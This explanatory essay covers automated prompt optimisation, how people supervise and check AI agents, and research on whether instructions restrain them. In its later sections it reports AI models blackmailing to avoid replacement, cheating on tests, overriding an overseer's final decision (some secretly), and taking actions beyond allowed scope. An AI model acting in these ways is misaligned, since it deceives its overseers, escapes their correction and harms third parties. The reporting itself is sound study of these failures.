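| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| Retraining the model's weights | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 runs per task on average, while the retraining used 24,000. But retraining did better on competition mathematics (38.0 against 32.0), and GEPA raised Qwen's score on IFBench, the test of unfamiliar rules, by only 1.7 points.

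The starting prompts were also very easy to beat. One told the model only to write a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version explains that the query should look for what the first search missed. If the summary gives the population of one parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A person who had read a few failures might have added the same advice. GEPA's prompts explain the task in far more detail than OPRO's one-sentence prompts, which probably makes them less dependent on one model's quirks. Prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen still raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

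### A small model trained to write prompts

These optimisers depend on general language models with no specific training in writing prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, October 2026) reported training a model for this task with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, wrote prompts for gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI. In each attempt, Qwen read ten traces of the larger model's work, each containing a question, the model's reasoning and reply, the correct answer, and whether the reply was right. Qwen then wrote one prompt to use for every question in the benchmark. Its reward was the share of the same ten questions that gpt-oss-20b answered correctly with the new prompt.

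For each set of ten traces, the model wrote eight prompts, and training favoured those that beat the others. If most of the eight led to four right answers and one led to seven, the model became more likely to write prompts like that one. A full training run covered 12,800 prompts and took 9 to 14 hours on five high-end chips. After training, the model needed only ten traces to write a prompt.

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate prompt writer on each of three benchmarks, Enigmata (logic puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (difficult reasoning problems) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). They also tested all three writers on deduction problems from JustLogic, which were not used in training. The table shows the percentage of questions gpt-oss-20b answered correctly, averaged over ten prompts from each writer.

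| Prompt writer | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained with RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |

The trained model also beat GEPA and TextGrad on Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, even though both optimisers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and could test their prompts on hundreds of extra questions. Both optimisers beat the trained model on PlanBench, where GEPA scored 50.8% and TextGrad 51.5%, and on JustLogic, where GEPA reached 65.5%.

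RLPE had a large advantage on the benchmarks where it won. It had trained on about a thousand questions from the same benchmark with the same task model, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were given only ten traces. Both did better than RLPE on JustLogic, which it had not trained on. These results are good evidence that training can improve a model's prompt writing, but weak evidence that a small trained model writes better prompts in general.

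Some of the gain may also come from making gpt-oss-20b reason more. The researchers ran it on its lowest reasoning setting and chose benchmarks where a higher setting raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. A sample prompt from training includes instructions not to guess and to write out every step. A user might get much of the same benefit from a higher reasoning setting, though that would cost more per question.

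The trained models had not been trained to revise prompts, but they did it well. On the same ten mediocre prompts, RLPE's revisions raised the Enigmata score by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol's and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5's. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the three performed about equally.

Revising their own prompts helped the models much less. Almost all gained under 3 points. The only larger gain was about 9 points, by the untrained Qwen on PlanBench, where its first prompts were poor. The experiment covered only one round of revision, but it gives no evidence that a model can keep improving its prompts by rereading its own failures.

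The skill transferred unevenly to other task models. The prompt writer trained on Enigmata read ten traces from each new model and wrote prompts for it.

| New task model | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

The only large gain was for a bigger model from the same family. The best of the ten prompts for GPT-5 nano gained 8.5 points, but the researchers chose it by its test score, so luck probably explains part of the gain.

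RLPE also needs a program that can mark every answer right or wrong. All four benchmarks consist of single questions with single replies, and Singhal and colleagues hope to study agents and open-ended work later. The manager could use a method like this to sort emails, but not yet to write a tactful apology.

### What happens when the score is wrong

An optimiser improves whatever the score measures. Suppose the manager thinks her agent's replies are too long, so she gives each reply 100 points minus one per word. The optimiser tries three prompts. The last three columns of the table show each prompt's average points under this score and two others she might have used.

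| Prompt | Words per reply | Correct replies | Brevity only | Brevity, correct replies only | 100 points if correct and under 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer the question fully." | 90 | 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 95 |
| "Answer in one short sentence." | 14 | 60% | 86 | 51.6 | 60 |
| "Reply only with OK." | 1 | 0% | 99 | 0 | 0 |

With her first score, the optimiser chooses the prompt that answers nobody. She notices and gives points only to correct replies. The second prompt now wins easily, although it gives four customers in ten a wrong answer, because brevity still earns more points than correctness. It takes a third score for the optimiser to choose the prompt she would have chosen herself. Even that score doesn't account for rudeness or promises of refunds, so a longer search might find a prompt whose letters are correct and short but insulting.

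Something similar happened during the RLPE study. PlanBench's original task accepted any valid plan for moving the blocks, however long. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 took advantage of this in many of their prompts, instructing the task model to take every stack apart and rebuild it from the table. One prompt included the line "extra moves cost nothing". Singhal and colleagues recognised the problem only after training and switched to a version that accepts only the shortest plans.

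The two leading models' prompts lost 23.0 and 20.3 points when the rule changed, and RLPE's lost 15.9. From these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol would have beaten RLPE by about four points under the old rule, but it lost by about three under the new one. The old prompts worked well for someone who only cared where the blocks ended up, but they would have worked badly for a warehouse that pays for every crane movement.

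Optimisers can also distort a clearly stated requirement. In their earlier PrefPO paper, Singhal and colleagues found that TextGrad had changed a request for "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". The change gives the model a safety margin and the result still passes the test, but the user had deliberately allowed any number from 50 up. A model acting as judge flagged this sort of manipulation in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the true rates are probably lower. Telling PrefPO's optimiser to make only minimal changes reduced its rate to 31%, but its prompts also passed the tests less often.

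Wahi describes worse cases from several months of running optimisers on legal documents and code. In one, an optimiser was supposed to bring a model's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to human ratings, but it replaced all the rating instructions with a placeholder. The model then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. Since the human ratings averaged close to 3, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser adopted the empty prompt as an improvement.

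In another case, a bug had labelled a contract as acceptable even though its tax clauses were missing. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the scoring system marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A third optimiser instructed the agent to use certain keywords in every explanation because the judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts.

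This is one engineer's account of his own systems, with small test sets, so it shows how such failures occur but not how often. A person who scores a prompt once with a faulty test gets one wrong number, but an optimiser keeps changing the prompt to raise the faulty score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that retraining a model or choosing among its answers can go wrong in the same way, and recommends keeping some evidence of quality separate from the score.

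An optimiser that uses only the average score can miss a problem, even when the score is accurate. Chen (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, warns that one fixed prompt may do well on average but fail to adapt to different kinds of request. If 90 of the manager's 100 test customers are private individuals and 10 are businesses, a prompt that serves 95% of the first group and 20% of the second scores 87.5%, higher than a prompt that serves 85% of both. The manager might still prefer the second prompt because her business customers place much larger orders, but the score doesn't account for order size.

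### Does this make human prompting obsolete?

There is a good case that software can write the prompts. Singhal and colleagues write that people increasingly hand prompt writing over to language models, and their trained model needs only ten traces to do it. Labelled examples are becoming less necessary too. PrefPO uses a model to judge which of two outputs better meets written criteria, then revises the prompt that produced the worse one. On nine reasoning tasks, GPT-4o averaged 71.3% with a plain prompt, 83.9% with prompts PrefPO had improved without access to correct answers, and 87.5% when PrefPO had the answers. An owner may soon need only to describe what good work looks like.

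However, few of these studies compare optimisers with skilled people. APE did, but on simple tasks with a 2022 model. GEPA and RLPE mostly started from bare prompts that any experienced prompter would have improved. In the PrefPO experiments, a ready-made prompt with three solved examples averaged 82.9%, only 2 to 5 points behind the optimisers that used correct answers, and it beat all of them on one of the nine tasks. An experienced person with the same examples and an afternoon to work might have closed much of the remaining gap.

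Optimisers also need a task that recurs. The manager answers emails every day, so she can collect 200 of them to test prompts on, and she will use a better prompt often enough to justify the work of finding it. But she cleans up her customer database only once, so she has no earlier clean-ups to score a prompt against, and her first full trial of a prompt would be the actual clean-up.

The other reading is that people's work shifts from wording prompts to setting requirements and tests. Someone still has to choose which emails go into the test set, label them, and decide how much a curt reply matters compared with a wrong one. *REprompt* (2026) takes its method for generating prompts from requirements engineering, the work of determining what a software system must do. The tax rules disappeared because of one bad label, so labelling emails may now deserve the care people used to spend on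 phrasing.

It also takes some ingenuity to design tests that an optimiser or an agent can't cheat on. One of Wahi's sets of 47 contract tests contained a faulty case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent could pass it, but several runs scored 100% because the agents had found files containing the expected answers. Without access to files, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now deliberately includes an impossible case in each set, so a perfect score suggests cheating.

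Models can automate some of this higher-level work too. Wahi used a model to label 39 of his 54 code projects, because he could not otherwise have built a test set of that size. Models can also draft test cases and questions for the manager about which mistakes worry her most, but the answers still have to come from her or from records of her past choices.

Both readings seem right about different parts of the work. For recurring tasks that a program can score, people will probably soon have little reason to search for wording by hand. They will still have to say what counts as a good result. But one person's tests may be enough for a prompt that runs a million times, so fewer people may do this work.

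Handing over the wording also has a drawback. Reading failures helps a manager find out what she wants. She may not know that refund questions need their own rule until she sees twelve of them in the wrong pile. If she leaves the failures to the optimiser, she has fewer chances to notice that the score is wrong. The finished prompt may not help her much, because it can be very long. In the PrefPO study, TextGrad's prompts averaged nearly 15 times the length of the originals. Wahi's empty prompt would have stayed in use if a person hadn't looked at it.

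## Can the person who gives the instructions tell whether they were carried out?

A supervisor may write an excellent instruction and still not know whether her agent followed it. Prompting only gives her practice in checking the agent's work if she can see mistakes soon after they happen. People in the image experiment, for example, could immediately compare each attempt with the target.

The shop manager gets similar practice from her letters, because she can read one in a minute and tell whether it sounds right. But if her agent merges the records of a father and daughter at one address, nothing looks wrong. She may hear about it months later, when the daughter rings about an order she never placed. If nobody complains, the manager will keep believing her prompt worked.

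Expert work is even harder to learn from. Someone who asks a model to draft a lease can read every sentence and still not know whether a clause would hold up in court. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that people can run code to see if it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check.

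### Do people question polished work?

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they did it at least some of the time, but that could include people who had checked only one answer.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A Claude model recorded whether users did each of 11 things, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The table shows how much more or less common some of the 11 behaviours were in those conversations than in the other 8,621.

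| What the user did | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People gave fuller instructions when they wanted a finished product, but they questioned the result less. This is surprising because they also revised more in these conversations, and across the whole sample, users who revised were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

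Polished output may have made people less careful, but Anthropic offers other explanations. Facts matter less in the design of a web page than in a legal analysis. Users may also have tested the app or shown the draft to a colleague, which is a better check than asking the model to explain itself but wouldn't appear in the conversation. The differences are correlations, and Anthropic found them by studying its own customers with its own model. They do suggest that people who give detailed instructions don't always visibly check the results.

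### Approving and interrupting

Users of Claude Code can approve each action separately or let the agent carry on and interrupt it if necessary. Anthropic compared these habits among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions were measured per turn, which is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping. They also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

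Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This is partly supported by a sample of 500,000 interruptions, in which the most common reason (32%) was to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, though in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

However, the data measure how often people step in, not what share of the mistakes they catch. People who approve every action have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action before it happens. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

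Long runs are also harder to watch. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In agents that developers built on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

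Having a person approve every step doesn't guarantee that they will catch a dangerous one either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 testers, hired by a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. In each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

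An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the commands it missed. Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result while promoting the classifier as the new default. Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people down, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims and notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

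In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. But people reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, and can compare it with what they wanted. Skill at stating requirements probably helps more with checking plans than with other kinds of checking.

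### More work than reviewers can read

A supervisor who checks well may still run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests. These are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

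The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
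| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code, but the share of changes that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes was also much larger, the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This evidence is limited because developers reverse a change only if somebody notices the fault, and the measure misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic management.

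Other studies disagree on whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

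### Explanations and misplaced confidence

The manager could ask the agent to explain its work. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), several studies have found that explanations make people agree with a model more often whether or not it is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking a model's answers against a document, passages from the document and explanations written by a model. Both made checking more efficient, but the passages made people rely on the model less, while the explanations made them rely on it more and miss more of its errors. The manager should therefore ask for the two original customer records and compare them herself before she reads why the agent thought they matched.

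People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take 99 seconds alone and 43 seconds with AI. The tasks actually took 94 seconds alone and 86 with AI, so AI saved about 8 seconds instead of the expected 56. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks but did not save time on easy ones.

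People may still overestimate how much time AI saved them after they finish the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are now old, and He and colleagues, who cite the 19% figure, estimate that AI raised each developer's output about 1.5 times. But a supervisor who underestimates how long a job will take will probably leave too little time for checking, which comes last.

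### Sampling 20 changes out of 200

Suppose the agent makes 200 changes to the customer database and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. The manager picks 20 at random and checks them carefully. The chance that her sample contains none of the four is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

She will therefore see no errors about two-thirds of the time. If she ran such a job every week, she would get a clean sample in about 34 weeks of the year, and might come to trust the agent too much. Beginners who try only three cases would see no errors 94% of the time.

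A clean sample of 20 is still useful for ruling out a large number of errors. If 27 or more of the 200 changes were wrong, she would find at least one of them over 95% of the time. But if only four were wrong, she would have to check 105 changes to be that sure of finding one. She would also have to recognise an error when she saw it. If she recognised only half of the errors she saw, the chance of noticing none of the four in a sample of 20 would rise from 65% to 81%.

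Tests written before the work starts can improve these odds, because a program can apply them to all 200 changes. She might require that no merged record combines two dates of birth and that the total of unpaid invoices stays the same. If such tests had an independent 50% chance of catching each wrong change, they would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

| Check | Chance of noticing none of the four errors |
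|---|---|
| Random sample of 20 | 65% |
| Random sample of 50 | 31% |
| Random sample of 105 | 5% |
| Tests on all 200 changes | 6% |
| Tests and a random sample of 20 | 4% |

Mistakes often have a common cause, though. If all four are of the same kind, the tests may catch all of them or none. The chance of missing all four is then 50% with the tests alone and 33% if she also checks the sample. So she should write tests for different kinds of mistake and still look at some changes herself for problems she did not foresee.

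Writing the tests first also makes her decide what counts as correct before she sees a plausible result. Practice in stating requirements carries over to checking here, because an instruction like "merge only when the dates of birth match" is nearly a test already. She should keep some tests where the agent can't read them, because Wahi's agents scored 100% by finding the expected answers.

### Judging work beyond one's expertise

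All of this assumes that the manager can recognise a bad change. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes early experiments in which Bowman and colleagues (2022) studied whether a model's help could bring non-experts closer to expert judgement. It also describes experiments from 2025 with four kinds of game, in which every method of oversight worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

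One of these methods is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single adviser argued for one statement, which was as likely to be false as true. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that chance could easily explain.

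The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. Going by the percentages, about 90 people seem to have judged the debates, too few to show that the group did better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the other, so it had more mistakes to correct, and the nine-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence of a real effect. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

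Having another model make the decision gave mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

A manager who questions her only agent about its work is in much the same position as the people with a single adviser. Asking a second model to argue the other side might help her, but she would still be judging arguments about things she doesn't understand.

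Another approach is to find checks that need less expertise than the work itself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements. Checking one requirement at random has a 2% chance of exposing the fault. The organiser would have to check 48 to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

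Some tasks allow much stronger checks. Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person can multiply a random list of zeros and ones by the model's answer, separately multiply the same list by the two original tables in turn, and compare the results. If the answer is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time, so five checks, each with a new random list, have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. Each check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

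More checks also mean more chances to reject good work. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of her checks, a perfect schedule will pass all 48 only 62% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove what such checks can guarantee for given error rates, but they do not measure how often people make these mistakes.

The manager's lease has no equivalent of the random list. She can pick clauses at random, but she can't tell whether they are sound, so she still needs a lawyer to read them.

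## Do instructions restrain a capable agent?

An agent can understand a rule and still break it, but unwanted actions can also have other causes. Suppose the shop manager wants her agent to work only on a copy of the customer database, and later finds changes in the live one. The agent may have misunderstood her instruction, perhaps because two files had "copy" in their names. It may have understood her but put another goal first, such as finishing the job when the copy turned out to lack last week's orders. Or she may have only told it to be careful and assumed it would know what she meant.

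Clearer wording can prevent a misunderstanding, and one more sentence can supply a missing rule. If another goal outweighed the rule, rewording may not be enough. The damage to the database looks the same in all three cases. The best clue to the cause is usually the reasoning a model writes before it acts, though that may not show what led to the action.

### Prohibitions in the 2025 tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and that he was having an affair. The scenario closed off milder options, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another, a competitor asked for a military contractor's secret blueprints, which the model could send.

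The researchers then added three prohibitions to the system prompt, including instructions not to spread personal affairs "or use them as leverage" and not to disclose confidential information outside the company. With these prohibitions in place, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell by about three fifths, from 96% to 37%, but its leak rate fell by only about a fifth, from 96% to 75%.

The models probably understood the rule, but another goal seems to have outweighed it. A rule against using affairs as leverage describes this blackmail almost exactly. In runs without the prohibitions, some models called the blackmail unethical in their reasoning and then carried it out.

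That goal also came from the system prompt, which had told the model that its main goal was to serve American interests, and the company was moving away from those interests. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 different goals in a version of the leak scenario with no threat of replacement. The leak rate was 84% with a goal about individual autonomy, 57% with the goal of serving American interests, and 2% with a goal of putting ethical principles first. Someone who writes an agent's prompt should therefore check the goal as carefully as the list of forbidden acts.

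Even without a goal in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, with only the threat of replacement as pressure. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, there was no blackmail, and only one run by one model ended in a leak. The scenario may also have hinted at blackmail, because an inbox with a secret affair, a deadline and no other way out resembles a thriller, and a model may infer from its prompt what kind of text it is continuing.

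METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often cheated on research tasks by exploiting how they were scored. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a small independent test of one such task, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference, but adding an instruction with more detail about the situation cut the cheating to three runs in ten. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. That clearer instructions didn't help is evidence that o3 hadn't misunderstood the task, but it also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, so ten runs don't establish why it cheated.

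*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested mostly 2025 models in eight settings where an unwanted action earns a high score. In one setting, an agent had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the scoring program checked little more than the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article it had never seen. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of invented answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The failure looks like the result of a missing instruction, since adding the instruction nearly eliminated it.

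Instructions worked less well in coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set problems in which one of the tests required a wrong answer, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. Telling the models not to write code for particular tests made them do it only slightly less often. But in a sales task, models almost stopped recording invalid sales to reach a quota once the prompt forbade it. The researchers point out that they knew exactly which trick to forbid. A manager usually won't know that, so her prohibitions will probably be less effective.

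Training that makes agents more capable can also make this problem worse. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its task 32% to 170% more often than the version without that training. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that it was larger in coding because much of the training consisted of coding tasks. Some of the versions without that training also cheated less because they couldn't get far enough into the task to cheat.

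### Newer models

The blackmail test gives very different results with the latest models. *From 8B to Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran Anthropic's scenarios on 22 models, 100 times under each condition. The table shows how often some of them turned to blackmail, with and without an added safety instruction.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
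| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

The instruction mattered most for models in the middle of the table. The newest Claude and GPT models didn't need it, and it barely affected DeepSeek Chat. Its effect also depended on the kind of harm. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the instruction cut leaks from 54% to 12% but left blackmail at 64%.

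Zero cases in 100 runs does not prove that the true rate is zero, because a model that blackmailed 3% of the time would still produce no cases about one time in twenty. The bigger doubt is whether these models recognised that they were being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in its reasoning. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. The scenario has also been public since 2025, so a low rate may partly reflect models recognising it.

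Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for failures in new situations. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on another model because it thought the experiment would harm that model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead had heard the objection and made a final decision to go ahead. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. The table shows how often some of the models changed or blocked the experiment anyway.

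| Model | Overrode the decision (out of 20 runs) | Did so secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |

Across all 12 models, the agent overrode the lead in 100 of 240 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0% blackmail rate in the other study but overrode the lead in most runs here, so a perfect score in one scenario is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. Most models told the team what they had done, but some overrides were secret. In one of these, Gemini admitted under questioning that it had put its own assessment above the lead's explicit directions.

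The totals exaggerate the risk in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and adjusted this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test, but it secretly sabotaged the experiment about as often in those runs as in the others.

A second simulation shows why obedience alone isn't enough. GPT-5.5 worked for the founder of a failing company, who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from his investors. In one run, it sent them his misleading figures and removed the payment from a company record, as he asked. It refused only to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. His instructions worked as he intended, so the failure was one of judgement. In another run, GPT-5.5 understood his order to stop taking actions but put the investors first, warning them and the company's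 lawyer.

Cheating has become rarer but has not disappeared. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 37.5% when the prompt told it not to. For the newer Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 37.5% and 20.0%. The instruction therefore reduced cheating by nearly half in the newer model and by a sixth in the older one. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer screen, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%, though that rise may be chance. These figures don't show whether the models knowingly broke the rule or didn't regard their actions as cheating.

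### What agents did in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the first internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's rules, which say to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour getting past a barrier that should have kept it off the site. Earlier models had given up at that point.

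The evidence does not show which kind of failure this was. The model may have treated the benchmark's rules as part of its assignment, which would mean it misunderstood whose instructions counted. It may also have given more weight to a complete submission than to the word "only". OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so the rule may have stopped affecting the model's behavior by then.

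OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. A supervisor can't reverse this sort of mistake by correcting her prompt. The company paused its use of the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. It gives no figure for how often the model obeyed such limits before or after these changes.

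The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. Willison quotes its report on 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, in which AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some of these targeted real people and organisations, though none succeeded and AISI knows of no harm. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed the behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. But AISI is unsure how far the model realised that it was dealing with real people. The model may have mistaken them for part of the exercise rather than knowingly put the objective first, so this case also remains open.

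AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated third-party software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, Astra continued even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope. OpenAI's usual safeguards were not active, and Astra may have known it was in a simulation.

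Astra's reasoning helps separate the explanations. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless, so another goal had outweighed the instruction. At other times it argued that nobody had explicitly forbidden the action, as if there were no rule. Where the instructions had excluded everything not on the list, that argument was at best a misreading.

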